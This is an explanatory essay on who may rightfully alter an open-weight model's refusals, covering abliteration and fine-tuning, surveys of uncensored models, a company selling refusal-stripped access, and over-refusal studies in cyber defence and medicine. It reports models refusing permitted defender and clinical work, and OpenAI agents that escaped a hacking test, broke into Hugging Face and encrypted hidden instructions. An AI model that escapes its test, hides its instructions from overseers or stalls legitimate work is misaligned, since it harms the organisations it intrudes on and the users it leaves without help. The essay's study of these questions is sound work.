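# Who may legitimately change an open-weight model's refusals

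## What happens to a model's refusals when its weights are published?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Most such models are trained to refuse certain requests, but anyone who has the file can weaken or remove that tendency. Suppose a hospital and a fraudster download the same model. The hospital wants help with psychiatric notes and medication plans, but the model refuses to discuss self-harm or doses. The fraudster wants scripts for scam calls, which the model refuses to write. Both reduce the refusals by much the same technical means, and both end up with a model that does what they want.

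Both characters are invented but plausible. In *Detection of Self-Harm in Electronic Mental Health Records*, Kormilitzin, Joyce and colleagues (2026) ran Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 inside the secure systems of Britain's National Health Service, where it found and dated episodes of self-harm in clinical notes. They wanted a local model because sending such notes to a commercial service may break patient-data rules. They did not change the weights, so a hospital that changes the refusals remains hypothetical, but it would have a real motive. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) put sixty clinical scenarios to six leading models. It describes a heavily safety-trained model that gives a physician a full schedule for tapering off benzodiazepines but refuses to give it to the patient who needs it, even though the clinical facts are identical.

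WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report by Huo Jingnan, describes a cybercrime forum user who wanted to get round a model's safeguards to make scam calls. Another user recommended a tool that removes refusals. How much this helps a fraudster is less certain. The UK AI Security Institute tested text models on fraud scenarios and found that they gave limited practical help overall, but that "uncensored" open-weight models, derivatives whose refusals someone has deliberately removed or reduced, gave noticeably more. OECD's *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws* (2026), an incident entry with a machine-written summary, reports thousands of exploited models. It lists poor platform security as a cause alongside missing safeguards, so it doesn't show how much of the crime depends on changed refusals.

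### How refusals get into a model, and how they come out

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, published with the open-weight models in August 2025, reports that the larger model has about 117 billion weights, in a file of roughly 61 gibibytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The same weights produce the model's refusals, its grammar and its knowledge of chemistry, so there is no separate refusal component for a user to find and delete.

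A model learns to refuse late in its training. The developer first pretrains it on a huge amount of text (trillions of tokens, or word fragments, for the gpt-oss models), which gives it nearly all of its knowledge and fluency. The developer then shapes how the model behaves, in a stage called post-training. OpenAI used this stage to teach the gpt-oss models to refuse a wide range of content, such as illicit advice, and to resist prompts designed to get past those refusals. OpenAI says the models follow its safety policies "by default", and someone else can change that default.

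Post-training seems to leave most of a model's underlying capabilities intact. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier work by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on chosen data) typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's capabilities and rarely alters the capabilities themselves. If so, a model that declines to explain something usually still has the knowledge to explain it. Developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering the pretraining text, as OpenAI did with some biosecurity material, which leaves little for a later modifier to uncover. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that filtering out whole scientific domains can build lasting safeguards, but that filtering aimed at simpler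 propensities, such as refusing harmful requests, does not.

A modifier, meaning anyone who changes a published model's weights for any purpose, can change its refusals in two main ways. One is fine-tuning. The hospital might fine-tune a model to teach it local abbreviations, and the same process with different data teaches it to answer requests it used to decline. Refusals can also fade by accident, even when the data have nothing to do with them. The other way is abliteration, in which the modifier suppresses refusals by editing the weights directly, without training. How cleanly this works depends partly on how refusal is spread inside the model.

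Both methods cost far less than training the model. OpenAI used 2.1 million hours of processor time on Nvidia H100 chips to train gpt-oss-120b, which comes to more than two million dollars even at an assumed low price of one dollar an hour. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. The two models are from different generations, so the ratio of ten thousand to one is only a rough guide, but even a large error would leave removing the safety training far cheaper than training a model. Abliteration can be even quicker, taking as little as a few minutes with current tools, according to WYSU.

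The size of the largest open-weight models deters some people from modifying them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that fine-tuning or even running these models takes substantial computing power and expertise. It adds that this gives limited protection, because a single well-equipped team can remove a model's refusals and release the result for everyone else to download.

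### Who corrects a closed model, and who corrects a published one

With a closed model, the weights stay on machines run by the developer or its partners, and people reach the model through an app or through an API, which lets other software send it requests. The developer can therefore update, restrict or withdraw the model for everyone at once. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI reversed after outside evaluators found the updated model excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm.

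The same control works against users who want fewer refusals. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, a closed model from Anthropic, refused nearly all of RareBench, a diagnostic test. API-level blocks returned empty text, leaving only six responses to score. The three other models tested refused nothing. On another medical benchmark, 39 of the 305 blocked responses contained substantial clinical reasoning, which the user never received. A hospital in this position can complain to Anthropic or pick another model, but it can't change the refusals itself because it doesn't have the weights.

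For a closed model, then, "correction" fairly clearly means that the developer changes refusals that are wrong in some respect, whether too many or too few. The developer is the default corrector because it holds the weights. Some people think it does not deserve that position. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote one of the tools that automate abliteration, complained to NPR of a "very small set of entities" that decide what is acceptable.

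Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service, and customers have used it to remove safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open weights would therefore leave the more basic weakness untouched. Both kinds of model do share this vulnerability, but the developer of a closed model can inspect what its customers are doing, shut down the service and keep the original weights unchanged. Publishing the weights removes these remedies.

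After publishing a model's weights, a developer can release a better version, but the old one keeps working. OpenAI acknowledges in its model card that it could neither add protections afterwards nor revoke access. Casper and colleagues, writing when gpt-oss-120b had more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the main host for such files, compare it with the GPT-4o episode and describe it as a release that OpenAI could not reverse. A developer may also ship separate filters that check a model's inputs and outputs, but a user who runs the model at home can switch them off. Tse and colleagues observe that a fix to an open-weight model works only if the people downstream choose to adopt it, so the developer can only try to persuade them.

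The developer still makes one important decision, which is when to publish the weights. Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. Vetted security partners first tested it under controlled conditions, then wider access followed through an API, and the company published the full weights only after its safety evaluations. Until the weights were published, someone could give access to one party and refuse it to another. After publication, Tse and colleagues write, there is "no mechanism to admit some actors and exclude others".

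Once a model's weights are published, anyone who has a copy can correct that copy, but nobody can correct every copy. OpenAI says, accurately, that "other stakeholders" will make their own decisions about the safety of the systems they build, but it doesn't name them. A deployer, meaning a person or organisation that puts the model to use and answers for that use, can adjust its own copy. This can include making the refusals stricter, and OpenAI suggests that developers fine-tune the gpt-oss models against any jailbreaks (prompts that get round refusals) they run into. A host such as Hugging Face can decline to carry a file. A government can legislate for its own territory, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) stresses that copies spread internationally.

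### Four questions that people run together

When people argue about whether someone "may" change a model's refusals, they often mean different things by the word. There are at least four questions here:

1. Can this person make the change? (ability)
2. Has the developer given permission for it? (licence)
3. Does the law allow it? (law)
4. Is the change rightful? (entitlement)

Publishing a model's weights largely, but not entirely, settles the question of who has the ability to change its refusals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, notes that many users will have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, and that the worry is about highly motivated malicious actors. People without the skill can already use thousands of uncensored models. Ability is the only one of the four that a technical safeguard can affect directly.

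A licence is the developer's permission, granted in advance to anyone who obtains the model. OpenAI released the gpt-oss models with a usage policy and under Apache 2.0, a permissive software licence that lets anyone modify and redistribute them. A hospital and a fraudster therefore have the same right to alter the weights. The usage policy may prohibit what the fraudster then does with the model, but OpenAI can't take back the weights.

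The law has more gaps than either side of the debate tends to assume. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification is significant. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that removing safeguards needs so little computing that it falls below any such threshold. If that reading is right, the fraudster's edit triggers no provider's duties, but that does not amount to legal approval of the edit, still less of the fraud. Much of the relevant law governs what people do with a model and hardly addresses the change that made it possible.

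Entitlement is the hardest of the four questions because no document settles it. A legitimate corrector is a modifier whose change to the refusals is rightful, and people disagree about what makes it so. The fraudster in the opening example has the ability and the licence to modify the model, and may face no rule against the edit itself, but on almost anyone's view has no entitlement to make it. A small clinic with a sound medical reason but no engineers may be entitled to make a change but lacks the ability. Separating the questions makes two bad inferences easier to spot. One is that anyone is entitled to change the weights because they are open. The other is that a change is an attack because the developer did not want it, which assumes without argument that the developer's wishes still bind people after publication.

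Legitimacy can refer to the person making a change or to the change itself. A hospital treats patients and answers to regulators, and a fraudster does neither. But if the hospital needs franker answers about doses and removes every refusal the model has, including those on weapons and child abuse, its good standing does not justify removing the unrelated ones. Conversely, a fraudster who only stops a model from refusing ordinary questions about medicines has made a change that many doctors would welcome.

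Legitimacy might instead depend on the procedure. The hospital's clinical safety board could review a narrow change, approve it and keep a record, or a technician could make the identical change one evening without telling anybody. In both cases a member of the hospital's staff makes the change, and the resulting weights are the same. Many people would still call only the reviewed change legitimate, because patients and colleagues had some way to object to it. Z.AI's staged release relied on a procedure of this sort, with vetting in advance. Publishing the weights removes the single point at which such a procedure could apply to everyone, although each hospital can still set up its own.

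Researchers who try to make refusals durable describe their goal as robustness against attack, but whether a change to a model's refusals counts as an attack depends on who makes it and why. Refusals that withstand everything a fraudster tries will also withstand a hospital that uses the same methods for legitimate work, and a test that counts how much fine-tuning the refusals survive would give the same figure for both. Developers may also remove refusals themselves. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI trained internal versions of it to comply with unsafe requests as a safety test, to learn what a capable adversary might get out of it, though the same training would count as an attack if a fraudster did it.

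Defining attacks by their content, regardless of who carries them out, seems to work much better for some refusals than for others. O'Brien and colleagues, for instance, test their models against further training on text related to biological threats, and few hospitals would claim a right to do such training. But for self-harm, drug doses or the wording of a scam, a clinician or a fraud investigator may need exactly the answer that the developer trained the model to withhold. For refusals like these, it is not obvious that anyone can call a model robust against attack before deciding whose changes count as attacks.

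## Who removes refusals, and what do they use the models for?

Studies of who removes refusals depend on what modifiers choose to publish, mostly on Hugging Face and on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Researchers cannot count a hospital that changes a model's refusals on its own computers and tells nobody, or a fraudster who does the same.

### How many uncensored models are there?

The most recent count comes from 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for 55 terms that suggest missing safeguards, including some in Chinese and Japanese, and collected everything from 15 accounts it already knew to be prolific. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted the 17,727 candidates and rejected about 30% as irrelevant. Of the remaining 12,360, 3,471 were original uncensored models and 8,164 were compressed copies of such models. The rest were 547 merges, which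 blend several models into one, and 178 datasets. 10a Labs acknowledges that no person checked the sorting and that it did not measure GPT-5's error rate, so these totals are approximate.

Two studies from the previous year got different numbers. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) counted 8,608 repositories, which are folders of files that usually hold one model each. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of cybercrime, counted 11,598 models. The three teams were counting different things.

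| Survey | Period | What it counted as uncensored | Total | Compressed copies in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Models with deliberately weakened refusals, plus their copies, merges and related datasets | 12,360 | 8,164 |
| Sokhansanj | Up to September 2025 | Models whose names, tags or descriptions matched keywords | 8,608 | No separate count |
| Lin and colleagues | March 2022 to July 2025 | Models that appeared to lack safeguards, including some that never had any | 11,598 | 8,647 |

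Sokhansanj's keywords included "uncensored" and "unsafe" but also "roleplay", and he kept doubtful cases. The maker of a role-play model may not have changed its refusals. Lin and colleagues used even broader criteria. They started from models whose status they knew and trained a neural network to infer the status of others from their descriptions and lineage, so a model with an uncensored parent and toxic training data would probably count as uncensored too. The most downloaded model on their list, with about 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, which had no refusals to remove because the French company Mistral published it without any moderation.

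The two surveys' counts are closer when copies are excluded. Without compressed copies, Lin and colleagues' total falls to 2,951, compared with 3,471 originals in the later survey. This is partly coincidence, since one count includes models that never refused anything and the other leaves out everything before 2024. Still, the counts suggest that by early 2026 there were a few thousand distinct uncensored models, each with a couple of copies on average. WYSU reports over 6,000 abliterated models alone, presumably including copies, up from about 600 in 2024.

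Download counts are a poor guide to how many people use altered models. *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026) describes altered models with "millions of downloads". Orr co-founded Alice, which does security testing for AI developers, so he has a commercial interest in the problem. Sokhansanj recorded 43 million downloads, but he points out that Hugging Face doesn't publish how many users they represent, and that one person who runs a model on a series of rented machines may download it again each time. For comparison, a single ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38 million.

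### Who publishes them?

10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that produce uncensored models and at least 1,011 that redistribute them. Only 24% of the producers also redistribute them.

About 61% of producers published only one uncensored model. These people may be hobbyists, and Sokhansanj inferred from repository names that individuals and small teams do most of the publishing, but neither study surveyed the producers. A single upload might come from a student trying out a tutorial, an engineer testing a method, or someone who objects on principle to companies deciding what a model may discuss.

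At the other end, 22 accounts made 31% of the originals. One of them used Heretic, Weidmann's abliteration tool, on 72 model families in 79 days. Someone working at that pace, nearly a family a day, is unlikely to be adjusting each model's refusals to suit a particular need. Producers published about 89 originals a month before Heretic appeared in late 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards. By early 2026, Heretic accounted for 54% of new originals. Of its users, 49% stopped after one model, compared with 69 to 75% of people who used fine-tuning.

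Redistributors compress models that someone else has altered, but don't remove refusals themselves. Compression stores each weight less precisely so that the file fits on a home computer, and it has little effect on what the model refuses. In tests by Lin and colleagues, compressed models answered 68% of harmful prompts, compared with 72% for the uncompressed versions.

Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, and some of them seek out uncensored models more than others. The busiest takes requests from users, and 80% of its output is uncensored models. The share is only 6% for another of the three, because its owner has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds. These people determine which changes spread. Other accounts made about 1,800 compressed copies of one producer's 192 models, and those copies would remain if Hugging Face deleted the originals.

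It is less clear how many people use the compressed copies. 10a Labs argues that compression is what makes a model usable by application developers, but Sokhansanj found that models labelled as compressed made up 47.5% of repositories and only 10.1% of downloads. His own data give some reason to doubt the download figure. The busiest redistributor alone had 21.5% of all the downloads he tracked, which is hard to reconcile with 10.1% for all compressed models combined. He inferred compression from labels without inspecting the files, and probably missed much of it.

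Redistributors did not change the refusals themselves, so it is awkward to ask whether they are legitimate correctors. They may still bear some responsibility for spreading the change, but that is different from being responsible for making it.

### Businesses that sell models without refusals

Dolphin, a family of uncensored models by one prolific developer, powers 499 of the 1,643 GitHub applications that 10a Labs found using or recommending uncensored models. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to convenience, because Ollama, a popular tool for downloading and running models on one's own computer, offers Dolphin by default.

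The AI service Venice commissioned Dolphin's developer to make an uncensored version of a Mistral model. The uncensored version reportedly refuses 2.2% of requests. Venice sells access to 144 models, many of them mainstream, and charges 20 cents per million input tokens for one of its uncensored ones. The model Venice commissioned circulates in the same way as a hobbyist's, even though a company paid for it. Volunteers made 73 compressed copies of it, and some 77 GitHub repositories now use either the model or Venice's service. These repositories include coding assistants, chatbots and at least one clone of WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals.

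In late summer 2026, Abliteration.ai, a company founded in Palo Alto in 2025, began selling access to a version of GLM-5.3 with the refusals suppressed, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. The altered version went on sale the month after Z.AI's staged release of the original. Customers can't download it, according to Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026). The company runs the model on its own systems, and customers use it through an API. Such hosting was unusual a year earlier, when Sokhansanj looked through the 529 models on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for API access, and found one uncensored model.

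The company's home page, *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API*, lists target customers including red teams (people who attack systems to find weaknesses), trust and safety staff, machine-learning researchers and defence contractors. The page is an advertisement, so it is little evidence of who signs up. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, quotes a co-founder who wants defenders to "move as fast as possible" by modelling what attackers do. On Product Hunt, a site for announcing new products, the service's creator gave a more everyday reason, which is that the same request gets different answers from different models and small changes of wording can trigger a refusal.

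Abliteration.ai replaces a developer's refusals with a filter whose rules each customer writes. The filter then allows, refuses, rewrites, redacts or escalates each request. In the company's demonstration, it lets a red team ask for code that exploits a known software flaw and blocks someone who wants help harassing a colleague. A company could use this to fit refusals to its work far more closely than any developer of a general-purpose model would, but a fraudster could also configure the filter to allow everything.

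Abliteration.ai, whose slogan is that its AI "doesn't say no", does keep some limits. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that its models won't produce text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm. The hospital in the opening example might therefore meet the same refusal it was trying to escape. Anyone who sells access to a model running on their own computers ends up deciding what the model refuses, whether or not they meant to.

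The company is less able to tell who its customers are. According to SC Media, it had not introduced robust identity verification, and it promises on its home page to keep no prompts or answers by default. Customers can send records of the filter's decisions to their own storage, which helps a hospital answer to its regulators but doesn't help anyone catch a customer who is committing fraud. Some security firms find such models useful for advanced red-teaming, while others would rather fine-tune existing ones.

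### What can an "ambiguous" application show?

In its best-known finding, the 10a Labs survey classed 411 of the 1,643 GitHub applications (25%) as explicitly malicious and the other 1,232 as ambiguous, meaning that they could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. It classed none as simply legitimate. General chatbots make up 37% of the applications and document-processing tools 16%. A program that summarises contracts using Dolphin is ambiguous because either a solicitor or a blackmailer could use it, but that is also true of ordinary office equipment such as a photocopier. The 75% classed as ambiguous is therefore not evidence that those applications are either suspicious or innocent.

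The malicious category depends on a judgement too. 10a Labs defines it as applications designed for hacking, fraud, malware or content that specifically exploits the absence of safeguards. Security testers also need hacking tools, and 257 of the applications are for cybersecurity. GPT-5 labelled the applications mostly from their public descriptions, so it could mark a legitimate tester's "hacking assistant" as malicious, and it would probably miss a fraud program described as a chatbot. Either error could be common, and nobody has measured which is more common.

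Lin and colleagues reached a very different figure on the same site. Two security professionals read GitHub repositories by hand and found 229 applications that used uncensored models. They considered most of these benign and only 14, about 6%, malicious. Part of the gap may be real, since their study ended before Heretic appeared, but the two teams also disagree about what is malicious. None of the 14 applications was for hacking. Thirteen were for sexual role-play or storytelling, and the other, which the team filed under the same headings, imitates Hitler.

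Lin and colleagues treat the models themselves more harshly. They list ten "malicious functionalities" that model-makers mention in their descriptions, including medical advice and anatomy (390 models) and self-harm and mental health (237 models) alongside hateful speech and offensive cybersecurity. If a hospital published its altered model with an honest description, the model would be counted as malicious. Lin and colleagues can reasonably say that safety-trained models often refuse such questions, but those refusals are also why a hospital would want to change the models.

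The same problem affects tests of what uncensored models will answer. Sokhansanj gave 50 "unsafe" prompts to 20 modified models and found that the models complied 80.0% of the time, against 19.2% for five unmodified ones. This is good evidence that the modifications work, but the prompts range from instructions for making methamphetamine to a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty. He included the latter because he was testing the models against Chinese rules as well as European ones. The added compliance therefore includes both answers that would help criminals and political speech that many readers would defend.

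### How good is the evidence of criminal and extremist use?

The best-documented case is Muah.AI, an erotic role-play service that had over 14,000 active users, with subscriptions starting at $19.99 a month. Lin and colleagues worked out from users' discussions that two of its models were renamed Dolphin models, and they cite press reports that the service hosted role-play prompts involving child sexual abuse. Muah.AI prohibits such prompts and has begun to remove them, though some users disguised theirs to get round the rules. It is unclear how many users wrote such prompts.

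For malicious code, most of the evidence is advertising. Lin and colleagues collected 16,106 listings from three underground forums and found 32 that concerned uncensored models. About 20 promoted applications such as WormGPT, and the others told readers how to build their own. The listings are good evidence that criminals want these models and trade advice about them, but weaker evidence that the products work, since sellers have reason to exaggerate. The forums also mention WhiteRabbitNeo, a service whose makers built their own uncensored model for offensive security work, so the same product attracts both criminals and security professionals.

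On GitHub, 10a Labs found nine programs devoted to generating malware. One user maintains a malware generator and a hacking assistant, both of which run on an unmodified Dolphin model. The user's own instructions and code supply the malicious purpose. Few people seem interested in the malware generator, which had 25 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks) when 10a Labs looked. Sokhansanj cites a team of researchers who got basic ransomware from an uncensored model, then refined it with a more capable model that still had its safeguards. Their demonstration is evidence that this is feasible, but not of how often criminals do it.

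The evidence on fraud is thinner. The forum exchange about scam calls is evidence that one user intended to make them and another was willing to help by recommending Heretic, but WYSU's account does not indicate that the calls took place. The UK AI Security Institute's tests on fraud scenarios make the threat more credible, but the institute did not observe any fraudsters.

Evidence of terrorist use is even weaker. The Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit organisation, reported that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research how much explosive would destroy Trump Tower. This is one person's boast about an unnamed system, whose weights may not have been altered. The Hitler imitation is easier to verify. Lin and colleagues gave it 192 prompts about Hitler and racial hatred, and it answered nearly all of them. They did not establish who uses it or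 why.

The scarcity of proven cases offers little reassurance, because it could mean either that misuse is rare or that it is common and well hidden. Hadley (2026), who runs Tech Against Terrorism, points out in *Guardrails Under Test* that the developer of a closed model "can see who is using it for what". Nobody can see this when a model runs on someone's laptop, so a plot that relied on such a model might come to light only through an arrest or a confession.

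### What follows about any one modifier

Suppose a hospital discovers that one of its technicians has published an abliterated model. The 25% in the 10a Labs survey is a share of applications, not of people who publish models, so it does not mean there is a one in four chance that she meant harm. The applications that other people build with her model also reveal little about her purpose. Dolphin's developer produced models that are now used in 499 applications, including ordinary chatbots and a malware generator, but did not write most of these applications and may not have written any.

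The surveys give some reason to think she may have had no specific use in mind. Many producers alter whatever model has just come out and offer it to anyone who wants it. If she did the same, the hospital would have to ask whether it is acceptable to remove refusals for strangers whose purposes she can't know, and her own good intentions would not settle that. If she had instead relaxed a few clinical refusals for use on the hospital's own wards, she would have a much better claim to be a legitimate corrector, and none of the three surveys would have counted her.

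## Do security, medical and fiction users have good reason to change refusals?

The technician who relaxes a few clinical refusals for her own hospital has a good claim only if those refusals were blocking proper work. Security staff, clinicians and writers all complain that refusals do this. Even where they are right, they may not need to alter a model's weights, because another model they could use may answer the same reasonable requests.

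The evidence that refusals block legitimate work is fairly good for security, patchy for medicine and mostly anecdotal for fiction. The evidence that people need to change a model's weights to avoid refusals is weaker in all three fields, and the most famous case suggests they don't need to.

### How often do models refuse people who defend computer systems?

The most direct measurement comes from *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student "blue teams" defend live systems against professional attackers. Everyone who asked a question had permission to do the work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Meta's open-weight Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct together refused 291 requests, or 12.2%.

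The refusal rate varied widely by task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (tightening a machine's settings against intruders), 34.3% about analysing malware and none about reading logs. The rate also varied by model, from 19.5% for Claude to 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama. A student who switched from Claude to Llama, the open-weight model, would probably have had about a third as many requests refused without changing any weights.

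These rates are probably too high. Campbell and colleagues detected refusals with a program that searched for telltale phrases, including "could be misused for", so a full answer with a warning attached could count as a refusal. Three of them labelled 200 responses by hand and counted 35% as refusals, while the program counted 50%. They accept that their figures are upper bounds.

The models refused 30.5% of the prompts that contained words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", compared with 11.2% of the rest. Campbell and colleagues tried to predict which prompts a model would refuse, scoring the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on attack vocabulary and claims of authorisation together scored only 0.572, while those based on a numerical summary of the whole prompt's meaning scored 0.827. The models seem to respond to a request's overall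 resemblance to an attack more than to particular words. This makes refusals harder for defenders to avoid, because they can change their wording more easily than the subject of their work.

Users can't rely on explaining themselves to avoid refusals. In the competition data, the models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned some kind of authorisation, such as being on the blue team, and 11.6% of prompts that didn't. When Campbell and colleagues had the authorisation removed from the prompts that mentioned it, the refusal rate for those prompts fell to 13.7%. For example, Llama refused to help a student who wanted a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network for a "competition try-out", but it supplied an outline when the rewritten prompt called the try-out a "challenge".

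The models refused 50.0% of prompts that had both attack vocabulary and a claim of authorisation, but the published percentages imply that there were only about ten such prompts. The broader comparison used somewhat more than a hundred. Campbell and colleagues also don't report testing the original wording a second time, so part of the drop after rewriting could be chance. We can safely conclude that stating one's authorisation did not reliably help. It is plausible, but less certain, that doing so makes refusal more likely.

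It is reasonable for a model to distrust such claims, since anybody can type them. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reports that attackers in recent breaches tricked models into treating the attacks as legitimate defence work. A model that accepted every such claim would help defenders, but it would also help any attacker who lied. Programmes that vet defenders outside the conversation try to solve this problem, but they are little use to someone who hasn't joined one when an attack begins.

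All three models date from 2024. Newer closed models are not clearly easier for defenders to use. CNA says Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passes cybersecurity questions to an older model, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has protections designed to block cyber work.

### What did the Hugging Face responders need?

In July 2026 Hugging Face's security team ran into these protections during a break-in. AI agents got into the company's production systems between 9 and 13 July. They turned out to be OpenAI's, and had escaped from a test of their hacking ability and gone looking for the test's answers. Hugging Face did not know this when it started to investigate. It had a log of more than 17,000 events and wanted to know what the intruder had touched.

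Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company first sent this material to leading models through commercial APIs. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained large volumes of real attack commands. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused "a large part of that work". In the student competition, reading logs was the only task that drew no refusals. Hugging Face's logs were full of live exploits, so a defender can infer very little from the type of task about whether a model will help.

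The team then ran Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The agents had hidden many of their instructions by splitting and encrypting them. Hugging Face's later technical report, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), credits open-weight models, particularly GLM-5.2, with deciphering most of these. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that the team recovered once it had reproduced the agents' key. Hugging Face estimates that the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

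Nothing in Hugging Face's disclosure suggests that it altered GLM-5.2's refusals. The account by noze is specific enough to name the file, a compressed version under Nvidia's name, and it doesn't mention any change to the refusals either. Compression alone would barely have changed them. These omissions don't prove that the refusals were left alone, and the team may have written special instructions for the model, but GLM-5.2 seems to have done the work with whatever refusals Z.AI had given it. According to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions*, the only party known to have switched safeguards off was OpenAI, which did so for the test that went wrong.

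So the incident is strong evidence that defenders need access to a capable model that will handle attack material, but not that they need to remove refusals. It is also evidence that they benefit from running the model themselves, because none of the attacker's data, or the credentials in it, left Hugging Face's systems.

Hugging Face ran a model but, as far as anyone has reported, didn't adapt one. People who cite the incident tend to blur this distinction. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". That is true, although his company's business depends on open models. Nvidia went further and concluded from the incident that defenders must be able to "inspect, adapt and run" advanced AI on their own infrastructure. It said this while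 the industry was petitioning American policymakers on behalf of open models.

The refusals delayed Hugging Face and made it find another tool, which is serious in an emergency. But it places the problem at the start of the log analysis and does not claim that the refusals let the intruder get any further. It also says that the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Some accounts exaggerate the harm. Help Net Security, for example, writes that effective defence would have been impossible without abandoning the commercial models.

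A defender could still have good reason to modify a model. GLM-5.2 happened to cooperate with this investigation, but Llama refused some of the students' requests, and another open model might refuse at a critical moment. Campbell and colleagues are especially worried about autonomous defensive agents. A person who gets a refusal can rephrase the question or do the job by hand, but an agent may fail without anyone noticing. The worry is reasonable, but they tested no agents and so did not measure how often this happens.

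Hugging Face advises other companies to have a model vetted and ready before an incident, and noze suggests naming the fallback model in the response plan and testing it. Testing would also show, before an incident, whether the model needs modifying. The security team has no need to change the weights if the model answers everything in a rehearsal, but if it refuses to explain a piece of malware, the team has identified a specific problem and can consider whether to remove only the cybersecurity refusals.

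### Do refusals get in the way of medicine?

Medicine has many more studies, and their results vary widely. At one extreme, Claude Fable 5 refused nearly all of a diagnostic test, as described earlier. At the other, a model acting as judge in *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) found no refusals in 1,600 answers to medical questions that came with false evidence, even though some of the questions were potentially hazardous. The more common failure was treating the false evidence as true.

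*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models on harmless instructions to a health-care robot. The models refused 11.9% of the instructions on average, and 44 of them refused fewer than 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%. Instructing a robot isn't the same as asking about a drug dose, but refusal rates vary so widely between models that a hospital facing constant refusals may simply have picked an unusually cautious one.

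Studies of over-refusal also measure different things. A common method is to write safe questions that sound alarming. *CLINIC* (2025), for instance, includes instructions for generating questions about killing cancer cells or the lethal dose of morphine, to see whether a model reacts to the words and ignores the context. This is a fair test of a crude filter, but because the questions are artificial, the results don't show how often a working toxicologist gets refused. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), a study of AI advice for cancer specialists, uses "clinical over-refusal" to mean failing to label a treatment recommendation as partly supported by the evidence, even if the model labels it as fully supported instead. A model can make this error while answering every question, in which case changing its refusals wouldn't help.

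A model can withhold an answer without refusing the whole question. *Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also assesses "safe completion", in which a model gives as much safe, general guidance as it can on a borderline health question without saying anything that would directly enable harm. This is often the more relevant standard for a clinic. A patient who asks about mixing two drugs and is only told politely to see a doctor hasn't strictly been refused, but may be no better off than if they had been. The position paper *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* argues that excessive caution can harm people, especially those with anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder, though it supports this with qualitative examples and no measured rate.

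Gringras, the source of the benzodiazepine example, provides the most useful evidence on whether anyone needs to change the weights. He wrote 22 clinical problems in two versions, one as a patient's question and the other as a doctor's consultation. He listed the steps a good answer should include and marked those likely to trigger a model's safety training, such as giving a schedule for coming off a drug. Five models covered 82.0% of these sensitive steps for doctors and 68.9% for patients. They covered the other steps almost equally, at 72.9% for doctors and 71.2% for patients.

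So the models often had the information and gave more of it to someone who wrote like a doctor. This is roughly the opposite of what happened to the students who said they were on the blue team. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because Gringras changed each question's style and some of its details as well as the asker's role. Still, a hospital whose doctors use a model directly may get franker answers by having them ask as doctors, and it would make sense to try this before editing the weights.

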